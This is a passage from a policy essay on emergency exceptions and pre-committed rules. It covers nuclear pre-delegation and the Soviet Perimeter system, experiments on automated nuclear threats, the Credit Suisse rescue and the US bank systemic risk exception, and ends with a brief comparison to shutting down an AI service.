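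There is a good argument for this, since drones can kill soldiers while an approval is pending. The memo also leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. But in the earlier model of escape clauses, the person who departed from the rule faced a penalty, while here much of the burden falls on the person who refuses. An official who doubts a system will find it easier to approve it for a limited time and then renew the approval.

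| Exception | Who grants it | Can officials act first? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46 | National market surveillance authority | Yes, police and civil protection authorities | After a limited period, with no maximum in days |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Court or independent authority | Yes, if they ask within 24 hours | When the permission runs out |
| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | No | No public time limit |
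| US emergency authorisation of medical products | Food and Drug Administration | Normally no | When the agency revokes it or the health secretary ends the underlying declaration |

### Whether exceptions protect the rule or replace it

Supporters of written exceptions can point to Germany's former defence minister Jung. After the court had removed his legal power to have an airliner shot down, he said he would give the order anyway. An official who expects to save lives by breaking a rule may well break it, and will then have a reason to hide what happened. A lawful exception lets the same official act and leave a record for someone to examine, and the rule survives because nobody has shown that it can be ignored.

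The opposing worry is that the exception becomes the normal route. If an assessment takes six months and an emergency request takes two days, providers and agencies will start filing emergency requests instead. Regulators who have approved twenty of these requests will find it awkward to refuse the next one, especially if nothing visibly went wrong after the earlier approvals.

The AI exceptions are too new or too secret to settle this, but American medicine has a longer record of emergency exceptions. During a declared emergency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may authorise an unapproved drug, vaccine, test or device. It must reasonably believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate, approved alternative may be available. During COVID-19, the FDA used this power for more than 400 tests and sample-collection devices alone. That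 number is large, but the emergency was real and no approved test for the virus existed when it began.

Some emergency authorisations ended within months, while others lasted for years. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on 28 March 2020, when President Trump was promoting it, and revoked the authorisation on 15 June after evidence showed it was unlikely to work. The public health emergency ended in May 2023, but many authorisations continued because they depended on a separate declaration. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over in August 2021, yet emergency authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines remained until August 2025, partly to cover younger children.

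An automatic end date may explain some of the difference. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the declaration that allowed such authorisations lapsed after a year unless the health secretary renewed it, and the flu authorisations ended in June 2010. Congress removed the one-year limit in 2013. The flu pandemic was also much milder, so the limit can't be the only cause.

The worst results came from an FDA policy of March 2020, which let companies sell antibody tests they had checked themselves, as long as they notified the agency. More than a hundred tests reached the market, many of them inaccurate, and in May the FDA began requiring companies to apply for authorisation. Two of its officials later called the original policy flawed. Article 46 is safer in one respect, because only police and civil protection authorities may use a system before the regulator has looked at it.

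The ordinary approval system survived all this, partly because manufacturers still wanted full approval. Article 46 gives AI providers a similar motive, because an emergency authorisation covers only one country, while a completed assessment opens the whole EU market. The maker of an autonomous weapon has no such reason to seek a review that the Pentagon has waived, since the Pentagon is already using the weapon. Waivers that expired after 90 days would force the department to decide again, with evidence from the field. But renewals can become routine, as with the emergency concerning Iran, which presidents have renewed year after year, so someone other than the official who granted the waiver should have to approve its renewal.

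## Automatic and pre-delegated nuclear retaliation

Governments were deciding in advance how to respond to emergencies long before AI became a concern. During the Cold War, a surprise attack on Washington or Moscow might have killed everyone authorized to order nuclear retaliation, so both superpowers made plans to retaliate without them. The United States gave senior officers conditional authority to order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that by some accounts could launch the country's missiles automatically.

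### What Eisenhower's commanders could do

President Dwight Eisenhower first gave American forces advance authority to use nuclear weapons in late 1956, against bombers attacking US territory. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the commanders in Europe, in the Atlantic and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range nuclear bombers.

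*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes several triggers in the instructions, including a nuclear attack on the United States, a submarine launching missiles at it, and a major assault on American forces abroad. Commanders could act only if they had no time or no means to consult the president, and their authority ended once they could reach him or his successor. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* shows that Strategic Air Command officers also had to authenticate an attack on the United States using procedures the president had approved.

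Eisenhower edited the drafts himself because he feared that someone might assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". But the final text mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-led armies had overrun those forces in West Germany using only tanks and artillery, the European commander could have started a nuclear war.

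The rule also relied on commanders to judge honestly whether its trigger had been met. The instructions required an attack to have begun, but in 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the longtime head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground.

John F. Kennedy kept the instructions, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". They remained in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander could mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide. But fourteen months later he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version.

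By 1968 the orders, now codenamed Furtherance, had become dangerously outdated. If the president was dead or missing during an attack, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied whichever country was responsible, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental (Burr 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). The 1959 instructions had treated "Sino-Soviet forces" as one enemy, but the two countries were now open rivals, and the orders could have led the United States to destroy China over a Soviet missile launched by mistake.

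Johnson's advisers met on 14 October 1968 to change this. Under the new orders, the United States could retaliate against either country, and it would not answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the old arrangement "dangerous", and Johnson approved the changes the next day, according to the National Security Archive. The rule had been brittle for years, but so few people knew about it that hardly anyone could object.

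### Always, never, and the problem of secrecy

In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) explains why no arrangement of this kind is fully satisfactory. Nuclear weapons must always be available when a legitimate order comes, even after a devastating attack, because an enemy who thinks it can prevent retaliation has a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other.

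A lock that needs a code from Washington makes unauthorised use harder, but it disables the weapon if Washington is destroyed. A commander with pre-delegated authority must therefore hold everything needed to launch. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, point out that this commander would therefore be able to make an unauthorised order look genuine to all subordinates. Besides preventing unauthorised use and keeping weapons usable, they add a third aim, civilian control. Pre-delegation formally serves this aim because the president writes the conditions for launch, but the officer decides whether those conditions have occurred.

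Pre-delegation made retaliation more likely, but it could deter the Soviet Union only if Soviet leaders knew or suspected that it existed. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The first published reference that Burr identifies dates from 1983. A secret authorisation, like a secret bet by Schelling's house buyer, binds the people who hold it without influencing the other side.

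Eisenhower accepted this partly because his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that if allies learned of the instructions they would restrict nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Publishing the details would also have helped the Soviet Union defeat the system. Feaver and Geers suggest that revealing some information helps deterrence but revealing too much undermines it. A government could have announced that killing the president would not prevent retaliation, while keeping secret which officers would carry it out.

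### How automatic was Perimeter?

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing unusual. Blair (1993) revealed in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the launches had been an exercise of a secret system for retaliating after the Soviet leadership was dead. He wrote that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were killed or incapacitated.

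Later accounts describe Perimeter as a system that relied on people. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), someone first had to switch it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

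The National Interest's *Dead Hand* reports wide disagreement about how autonomous Perimeter was and whether it still exists. Everything after the officer's decision could have been automatic, which may explain part of the disagreement. Special command missiles would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to whatever weapons had survived. The journalist David Hoffman, quoted in Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), described Perimeter as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given its order. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, has described the system as improved and working.

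The most detailed account of Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel whom Wired interviewed in 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* summarises the interview and gives 1985 as the year the system came into service. Yarynich was well placed to know, but one participant's memories are weak evidence for something this important.

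If Perimeter became public only in 1993, it could not have deterred the United States during the Cold War unless American leaders had learned of it some other way. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but fails to announce it in time.

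But Yarynich thought that Perimeter also helped to calm Soviet leaders. A leader who sees a warning on a screen and believes that he will be unable to retaliate in fifteen minutes is under enormous pressure to launch at once. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to find out whether the warning is real. This works equally well if the system is secret. On this account, Perimeter made a false alarm less dangerous, provided that a real explosion was needed to set it off.

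### Testing an automated threat on voters and members of parliament

No government is known to have publicly threatened another with an automated launch system, so there is no historical record of how a target would react. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran survey experiments with 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024.

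The scenario was set in 2030, after Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. All participants first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use. Citizens then read one of two explicit threats to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO attacked his forces this way. In one, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. The members of parliament (MPs) read both threats in random order.

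The researchers measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether respondents supported or opposed crossing it.

Explicit threats worked better than the vague one. In the first study, the share of citizens who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The effect of automation itself was less consistent:

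| Automated threat compared with the explicit threat under Putin's control | Citizens, 2023 | Citizens, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No reliable difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher | No reliable difference | 0.18 higher on a seven-point scale |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No reliable difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

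The wording may explain part of the large effect in 2023. Citizens in that study read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed this sentence from the later studies because a real system might well include an override.

The MPs' answers are harder to interpret. Automation made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, although it barely raised their estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that MPs expected voters to forgive them more easily for backing down from something unprecedented. The evidence is also fairly weak. The p-value for the 0.18-point difference is about 0.04, but the researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they expected. Testing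 for a difference in either direction would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual limit of 0.05.

Explicit threats had drawbacks for Russia too. They made British citizens more hostile to it, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly add to these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong.

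Answering a questionnaire is very different from deciding whether to risk a nuclear attack on London. Respondents had no classified briefings, no pressure from allies and no deadline, and most MPs would have little say in such a decision. A real government would also have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing, which may be the biggest obstacle to an automated threat. The scenario removed that doubt by telling respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on.

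The experiments also tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion, whereas Perimeter and Eisenhower's instructions mainly concerned retaliation. People may already expect a country to retaliate after a nuclear attack, in which case automation would add less to the threat's credibility.

### What players do in crisis games

War games let people react to each other, which surveys don't. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), included a war game in which players commanded forces with autonomous systems. The players changed how much autonomy those systems had to signal resolve, much as Schwartz and Horowitz would predict. But the systems' speed also led to unintended escalation. One exploratory game can show that this is possible but not how often it would happen, and RAND recommended running more games.

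CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test, a set of randomised crisis games that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023. Players were unsure how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its armed forces. They generally combined diplomatic, economic and military measures, and the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. These findings are compatible with the British results, because CSIS varied a rival's general use of AI, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz described a machine that would launch a nuclear weapon in response to a specific act.

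An enemy could also attack the automated system itself. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. Automation gives an enemy a reason to strike first if that enemy believes it can disable the system.

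### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in August 2019 that the United States might need an automated system of its own. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one about 15. Lowther and McGiffin feared that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president with six minutes or less to detect an attack, choose a response and transmit the order.

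They considered four solutions. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike and respond later, attack first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or put fast weapons near its rivals to push them into arms control. The fourth option was an AI that would detect an attack, select a response from a list the president had already approved, and order it. This would go further than Perimeter, because the machine would assess the threat and select the response.

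Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI often fails and that nuclear war offers no practice games for it to learn from. They insisted that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions rather than any particular solution.

O'Brien (2019) argued in *Whither Skynet* that the time leaders have to respond was not shrinking much. Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over long distances than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning, even if its exact target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but not command posts in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast have been a real danger to Washington for decades.

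He also doubted that a machine could get accurate information about what was happening. An enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and attack the sensors and communications once it began. Computers excel at Go, but in that game the whole board is always visible. AI has improved a lot since 2019, but a better model still can't recover accurate data from a satellite that an enemy has destroyed or fed false signals.

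O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup communications, an Air Force One that can refuel in flight, and sealed letters for submarine commanders to open if their government has been destroyed. The letters are a form of pre-delegation, but a person still has to carry out the instruction, from a submarine that an enemy would struggle to find. An essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019) proposed "decide under attack" as a third option for a president, besides launching immediately or doing nothing. It warned that time pressure, confusion and the belief that only the other two options exist make a disastrous mistake more likely than people who have never rehearsed the process may think.

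These alternatives address the fear that makes automation attractive, because nobody has to respond within six minutes if enough weapons and commanders will survive. But they are expensive. Lowther and McGiffin estimated that a force built to absorb a first strike would require a radical change to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

### Promises to keep a human in control

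Some governments have since committed instead to keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to this in November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office, and Britain and France have made similar commitments. Schwartz and Horowitz list these four countries as having made such commitments, but not Russia, which has Perimeter.

The following month, the US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A statute is a firmer basis for the promise than a summit statement. But the provision only declares a policy and sets no penalty for breaching it, and a later Congress could change it.

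Outsiders would find any of these promises very hard to verify. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program sends the launch order. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret software a government has, and engineers could change it after the inspectors left. Outsiders may learn little even from watching a test. American intelligence followed both missiles in the 1984 Perimeter test but did not recognise what the Soviets were testing.

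The promise may still be more credible than this suggests, because a government gains little by breaking it in secret. Automating weapons can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The remaining motive, which Yarynich described, is to be sure of retaliating, and it is weaker for governments with submarines that can survive an attack.

It is also unclear what human control means. Under Perimeter, an officer in a bunker would have made the decision, and under Eisenhower's arrangement, his commanders would have. Both kept the decision with humans, but not with a national leader. A president with six minutes to decide and only a computer's recommendation to go on may also have little real control. The pledges would be more useful if they specified who must decide, what information that person must have and whether an AI system may recommend a launch.

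### What the human was there to stop

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would not have reacted to the warning because it waited for explosions, whereas the system in their scenario would have launched on the warning.

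If nuclear retaliation is automated, an enemy can no longer ignore a threat in the hope that an officer will hesitate. But automation also removes the doubt that made Petrov hesitate over a false alarm. If a convincing false alarm occurs on average once every 20 years and officers catch nine out of ten, the chance of a mistaken launch over 20 years is about 10 percent. It rises to about 64 percent if a machine launches on every such alarm.

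Automation would have to prevent many deliberate attacks to make up for the mistaken launches it could cause. If the chance of a deliberate attack over 20 years was 5 percent, even a machine that deterred every attack could reduce the danger by only 5 percentage points. For this to be worthwhile, convincing false alarms would have to occur less than about once every 350 years, assuming that a mistaken launch is as bad as a deliberate attack.

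Nobody knows the true rates. A false alarm that ends harmlessly can be evidence that the safeguards work or that disaster is close, a problem the political scientist Scott Sagan, cited in a Hudson Institute paper, called "the catch 22 of close calls". Requiring several signals, as Perimeter did, makes errors rarer. If two sensors each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. But an accidental nuclear explosion near a command centre, much like the accident McNamara feared, could produce the blast, the radiation and the broken communications at once.

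A mistaken launch is also harder to undo when no people are involved. Eisenhower's instructions to Atlantic Command, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told commanders to warn the crews of retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets, but a ballistic missile has no crew to recall. Engineers could give an automated system an override that works until launch, but an enemy who knew about it could hope someone would use it.

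## A bank rescue plan that was ready and not used

Bank regulators have had to decide whether to carry out their emergency rules, a decision no government has actually faced with its orders for nuclear retaliation. After 2008, governments passed laws meant to make investors rather than taxpayers bear the losses when a large bank failed. In March 2023, Credit Suisse came closer to testing those laws than any other globally important bank had. The Swiss regulator had a plan ready to sign, but the government arranged a sale instead.

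### How a large bank is supposed to fail

The planned procedure, called resolution, follows an international standard that the G20 countries endorsed in 2011. *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, explains the standard. Regulators write a plan for each of the biggest banks in advance, together with the foreign regulators who would have to cooperate. If the bank fails, its home regulator takes control over a weekend, replaces the managers if necessary, and makes investors absorb the losses. The bank then opens on Monday with its customers' accounts intact.

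The main tool is the bail-in, which turns a bank's lenders into its owners. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 85 of deposits, 5 of shares, 2 of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, and 8 of ordinary bail-in bonds. It then loses 10. The regulator cancels the shares and the AT1 bonds, and converts the bail-in bonds into new shares. The bank now has assets of 90 and deposits of 85, so the former holders of the bail-in bonds own a solvent bank worth 5. Neither the depositors nor the state lose any money. Since 2015, an international standard has required the largest banks to keep enough shares and bonds of this kind outstanding.

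Part of the promise is that shareholders lose money first, then AT1 holders, then the rest. Lenders who believe this will charge a risky bank more, which gives the bank a reason to be careful. The promise is also time-inconsistent, because by the weekend of the failure it is too late to make the bank careful, and the authorities have less reason to keep it.

### Five days in March

Credit Suisse had been losing money and customers for months. In October 2022, a rumour on social media set off withdrawals of more than 100 billion Swiss francs. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, began drafting a resolution order that month and rehearsed the valuation in November with American and British officials.

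The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) describes the bank's final days. On Wednesday 15 March 2023, the chairman of the Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder, said it would not invest more. Withdrawals accelerated, and that night Credit Suisse asked the central bank for emergency loans. Officials had already contacted UBS, Credit Suisse's larger rival, about a merger, and they wanted a solution before markets opened on Monday.

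By Saturday evening, FINMA had an order ready to sign. It had coordinated it with authorities abroad and approached a possible new chief executive. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders and AT1 holders and converted all the bail-in bonds to equity. According to the Financial Stability Board, Credit Suisse would have reopened with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a very large cushion against losses.

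On Sunday the two banks agreed to merge. UBS had first offered 1 billion francs, which Credit Suisse called unacceptable, and the price rose to 3 billion after the government increased its guarantees. An emergency ordinance removed the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on the deal. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS bore the first 5 billion. Including the central bank's loans, the public sector made 257 billion francs available. The federal budget took no loss, because UBS gave up the guarantee in August 2023 and Credit Suisse repaid the state-backed loans.

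### Why officials put the plan aside

A bail-in would have imposed losses on holders of more than 50 billion francs of securities, and the Swiss authorities feared that doing this days after several American banks had failed would spread panic. They also doubted that customers would trust Credit Suisse on its own, however much capital it had, whereas a sale to UBS offered immediate certainty. They had considered nationalisation too, but it seemed worse for taxpayers.

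Some legal risk also remained. American investors held many of the bonds, and under US law converting them into shares counts as a sale that must be registered or exempt from registration. The US securities regulator doesn't confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its own lawyers' opinion. Still, FINMA thought it had found a lawful method.

The plan also lacked a public source of emergency loans for banks in resolution, which Swiss law should have provided. The Financial Stability Board had recommended in 2016 that governments set one up, because a bank with plenty of capital can still run out of cash. FINMA and the central bank wanted one by 2018, but the government did not settle the outline of a bill until 2022. Officials therefore needed an emergency ordinance whichever option they chose.

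The Financial Stability Board concluded that the episode showed the framework was sound, because it had given the Swiss an alternative they could have carried out. That test is generous, since the board wrote the standard, its members include the authorities involved, and no one can tell whether an unused plan would have worked. But the board's review also contains evidence against the official fears. Foreign regulators said they were ready to support the resolution and confident that it could go ahead. A Swiss expert group quoted in the review interviewed foreign authorities and private institutions, and most of them thought a global crisis much less likely than the Swiss central bank and finance department did.

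The parliamentary inquiry judged the merger appropriate in the circumstances, and the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, read this as confirmation that the takeover was preferable to the alternatives. But the inquiry casts doubt on FINMA's statement to the Financial Stability Board that it would have enforced the resolution if the merger talks had failed. After 79 hearings, the Parliamentary Investigation Committee could not establish what the authorities would have done. Resolution, temporary state ownership, a forced sale and bankruptcy all remained possible. The resolution plan was ready, but the authorities had apparently not agreed to use it, or any other option, if the merger failed.

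FINMA also regarded resolution as a last resort, available only if nothing else would stabilise the bank equally well. On that view, the law authorised FINMA in advance to use resolution but did not require it, so arranging a sale broke no rule. Investors who had heard that large banks would no longer get public support could reasonably have understood this as a firmer commitment.

Even a resolute official might set such a plan aside. Suppose a rescue costs 15 and a general banking panic would cost 500. The rescue is worthwhile if following the plan would raise the chance of a panic by more than 3 percentage points, so an official who is 95 percent sure that the plan is safe will still choose the rescue. If the rescue also does 20 of damage by encouraging other banks to take risks, the threshold rises to 7 points and the same official should follow the plan. But that damage would come later,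 probably under a different official, while a panic would be immediate and visible to everyone.

Lenders can work this out beforehand. If a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing each year and its bondholders would then lose half their money, they should demand an extra 1 percent in interest. If they expect a rescue three times out of four, they will demand only 0.25 percent. On 50 billion francs of bonds, the lower rate saves the bank 375 million a year and gives it much less reason to be careful.

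### The bonds and the court

Credit Suisse's shareholders received 3 billion francs, while FINMA ordered the bank to write off AT1 bonds with a face value of about 16 billion. This reversed the usual order, in which shareholders bear losses before bondholders. The announcement unsettled the market for such bonds elsewhere, though this contagion was smaller than the one the Swiss had avoided. The Bank of England and authorities in Hong Kong and the European Union issued statements to reassure investors.

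About 3,000 investors appealed. On 1 October 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order in a partial decision on one of the cases. The court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) gives two main reasons. First, the bond contracts allowed a write-off only after a defined event, which had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the state's support provided cash rather than capital. Second, no statute clearly permitted the order. The government had added a provision to its emergency ordinance on the day of the merger to authorise the order, but the court found that provision unconstitutional for several reasons, including that it violated property rights.

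FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The Federal Administrative Court had not decided whether to reverse the write-off, so its ruling did not give the investors their money back. On 22 October, it suspended all the other cases until the Supreme Court rules (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). At the start of 2026, the ruling that the order was unlawful was therefore not yet final.

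The AT1 holders would also have lost everything under the resolution plan, but they would have had a weaker complaint because the shareholders would have lost everything first. Departing from the plan left a dispute over 16 billion francs that was still in court more than two years later.

The ruling also shows that the contracts' trigger was brittle. It depended on capital, but Credit Suisse failed because customers withdrew their cash. Capital was a poor warning sign in other ways too. In 2017, FINMA granted the bank's parent company a "regulatory filter", which changed how its regulatory capital was calculated but didn't change its accounts. When the company first applied the filter, at the end of 2019, it added about 15 billion francs to that capital, nearly twice FINMA's estimate. Without the filter, the company's capital ratio would have fallen to 5 percent by late 2022, well below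 the minimum. The inquiry considered the filter lawful but inappropriate. American rules had a similar weakness, as GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had warned in 2011. Their triggers for intervening in weak banks relied on capital, which is a late sign of trouble.

### The American escape clause

The United States faced the same choice a week earlier, but its law already set out how officials could depart from the rule. Since 1991, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits up to $250,000, has had to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. It cannot protect deposits above that limit if doing so would cost the fund more. Congress wrote this rule after regulators in the 1980s increased losses by keeping failing banks open.

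The escape clause is called the systemic risk exception, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) describes the rules for using it. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the president, must then find that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that the exception would avoid or reduce that harm. The secretary must notify Congress within three days, and GAO must review the decision. The banking industry must repay any loss.

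Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March. The FDIC first followed the rule and moved only the insured deposits to a new bank. Staff started work on the exception on Saturday. On Sunday Signature Bank failed too, and the only valid bid for Silicon Valley Bank did not pass the cost test. The FDIC and Federal Reserve boards voted unanimously for the exception, and the Treasury secretary agreed. By that evening the government had guaranteed every deposit at both banks, which opened on Monday.

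| | Credit Suisse | Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Legal route around the plan or rule | An emergency ordinance written that week | An exception in force since 1991 |
| Who had to agree | The government, a parliamentary committee and both banks' leaders | Two boards and the Treasury secretary, after consulting the president |
| Who lost | AT1 holders, and shareholders in part | Shareholders and bondholders, but no depositors |
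| Who carried the public cost | The state and central bank, as a risk | 110 banks with large uninsured deposits, which must cover about $16.7 billion |

The American clause made for a cleaner departure from the rule, with signatures, written reasons and a bill for the cost. It was probably less effective as a restraint, because the officials who invoke it don't pay that bill, and requiring several votes gives little protection when all the voters have the same alarming information and the same deadline. During the 2008 crisis, officials used the clause to justify two programmes open even to healthy banks, and in 2010 Congress confined it to banks that had already failed. Officials have invoked it six times in all. A recent law adds another check after the fact by requiring a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its own supervision.

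GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) found that the guarantee probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week and then stabilized. GAO could not tell what would have happened without the guarantee, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that other banks might have survived on their own.

### Whether investors believed the promise

In July 2023, the Financial Stability Board interviewed representatives of 13 large global investors. They said the market had mostly expected Credit Suisse to enter resolution and its bondholders to take losses. This is direct evidence that the promise had some credibility, but it relies on a few people's recollections of what they had expected.

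Bond prices are harder to misremember, and they show that investors expected heavy losses. On the Friday before the merger, Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds were worth about 5 billion francs, or 31 percent of their face value. But AT1 holders stood to lose everything in a resolution and did lose everything in the merger, so the price doesn't show which outcome investors expected. It also doesn't show what they expected for the much larger stock of bail-in bonds, whose holders the merger spared.

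The American depositors are better evidence. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March, and they had little reason to do so if they were sure of a rescue. The next day, some companies sold their uninsured claims for 90 cents on the dollar to pay their staff. Desperate sellers accept low prices, but buyers confident of a full guarantee by Monday would have bid more. Without the exception, uninsured depositors at the two banks would have lost about 10 percent on average, according to the FDIC's figures.

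These depositors seem to have taken the no-rescue rule seriously, which helped make it fail, as happened with China's circuit breaker. They rushed to withdraw their money because they thought they could lose it, and the run persuaded officials to protect them. The rule will probably be less credible next time, because officials protected depositors at two banks that few people had thought too big to fail. GAO's review of 18 studies also found that protecting all deposits can lead banks and depositors to expect future bailouts.

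### Shutting down a widely used AI service

Officials considering a shutdown order for a widely used AI service would face a similar temptation to spare it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, even companies that banked elsewhere paid their staff late because their payroll firms used it, and an AI service could have dependants just as hidden. But a shutdown removes the service itself, whereas resolution keeps a bank's services running while investors absorb the losses. Nobody could create a substitute AI system over a weekend the way a central bank can create money to stop a run. Selling Credit Suisse to UBS dealt with the immediate danger, which was a loss of confidence. A dangerous AI system would still be running, and still be dangerous, after a transfer to a more trusted company, so officials unwilling to order a shutdown might have no equivalent of the merger to fall back on.
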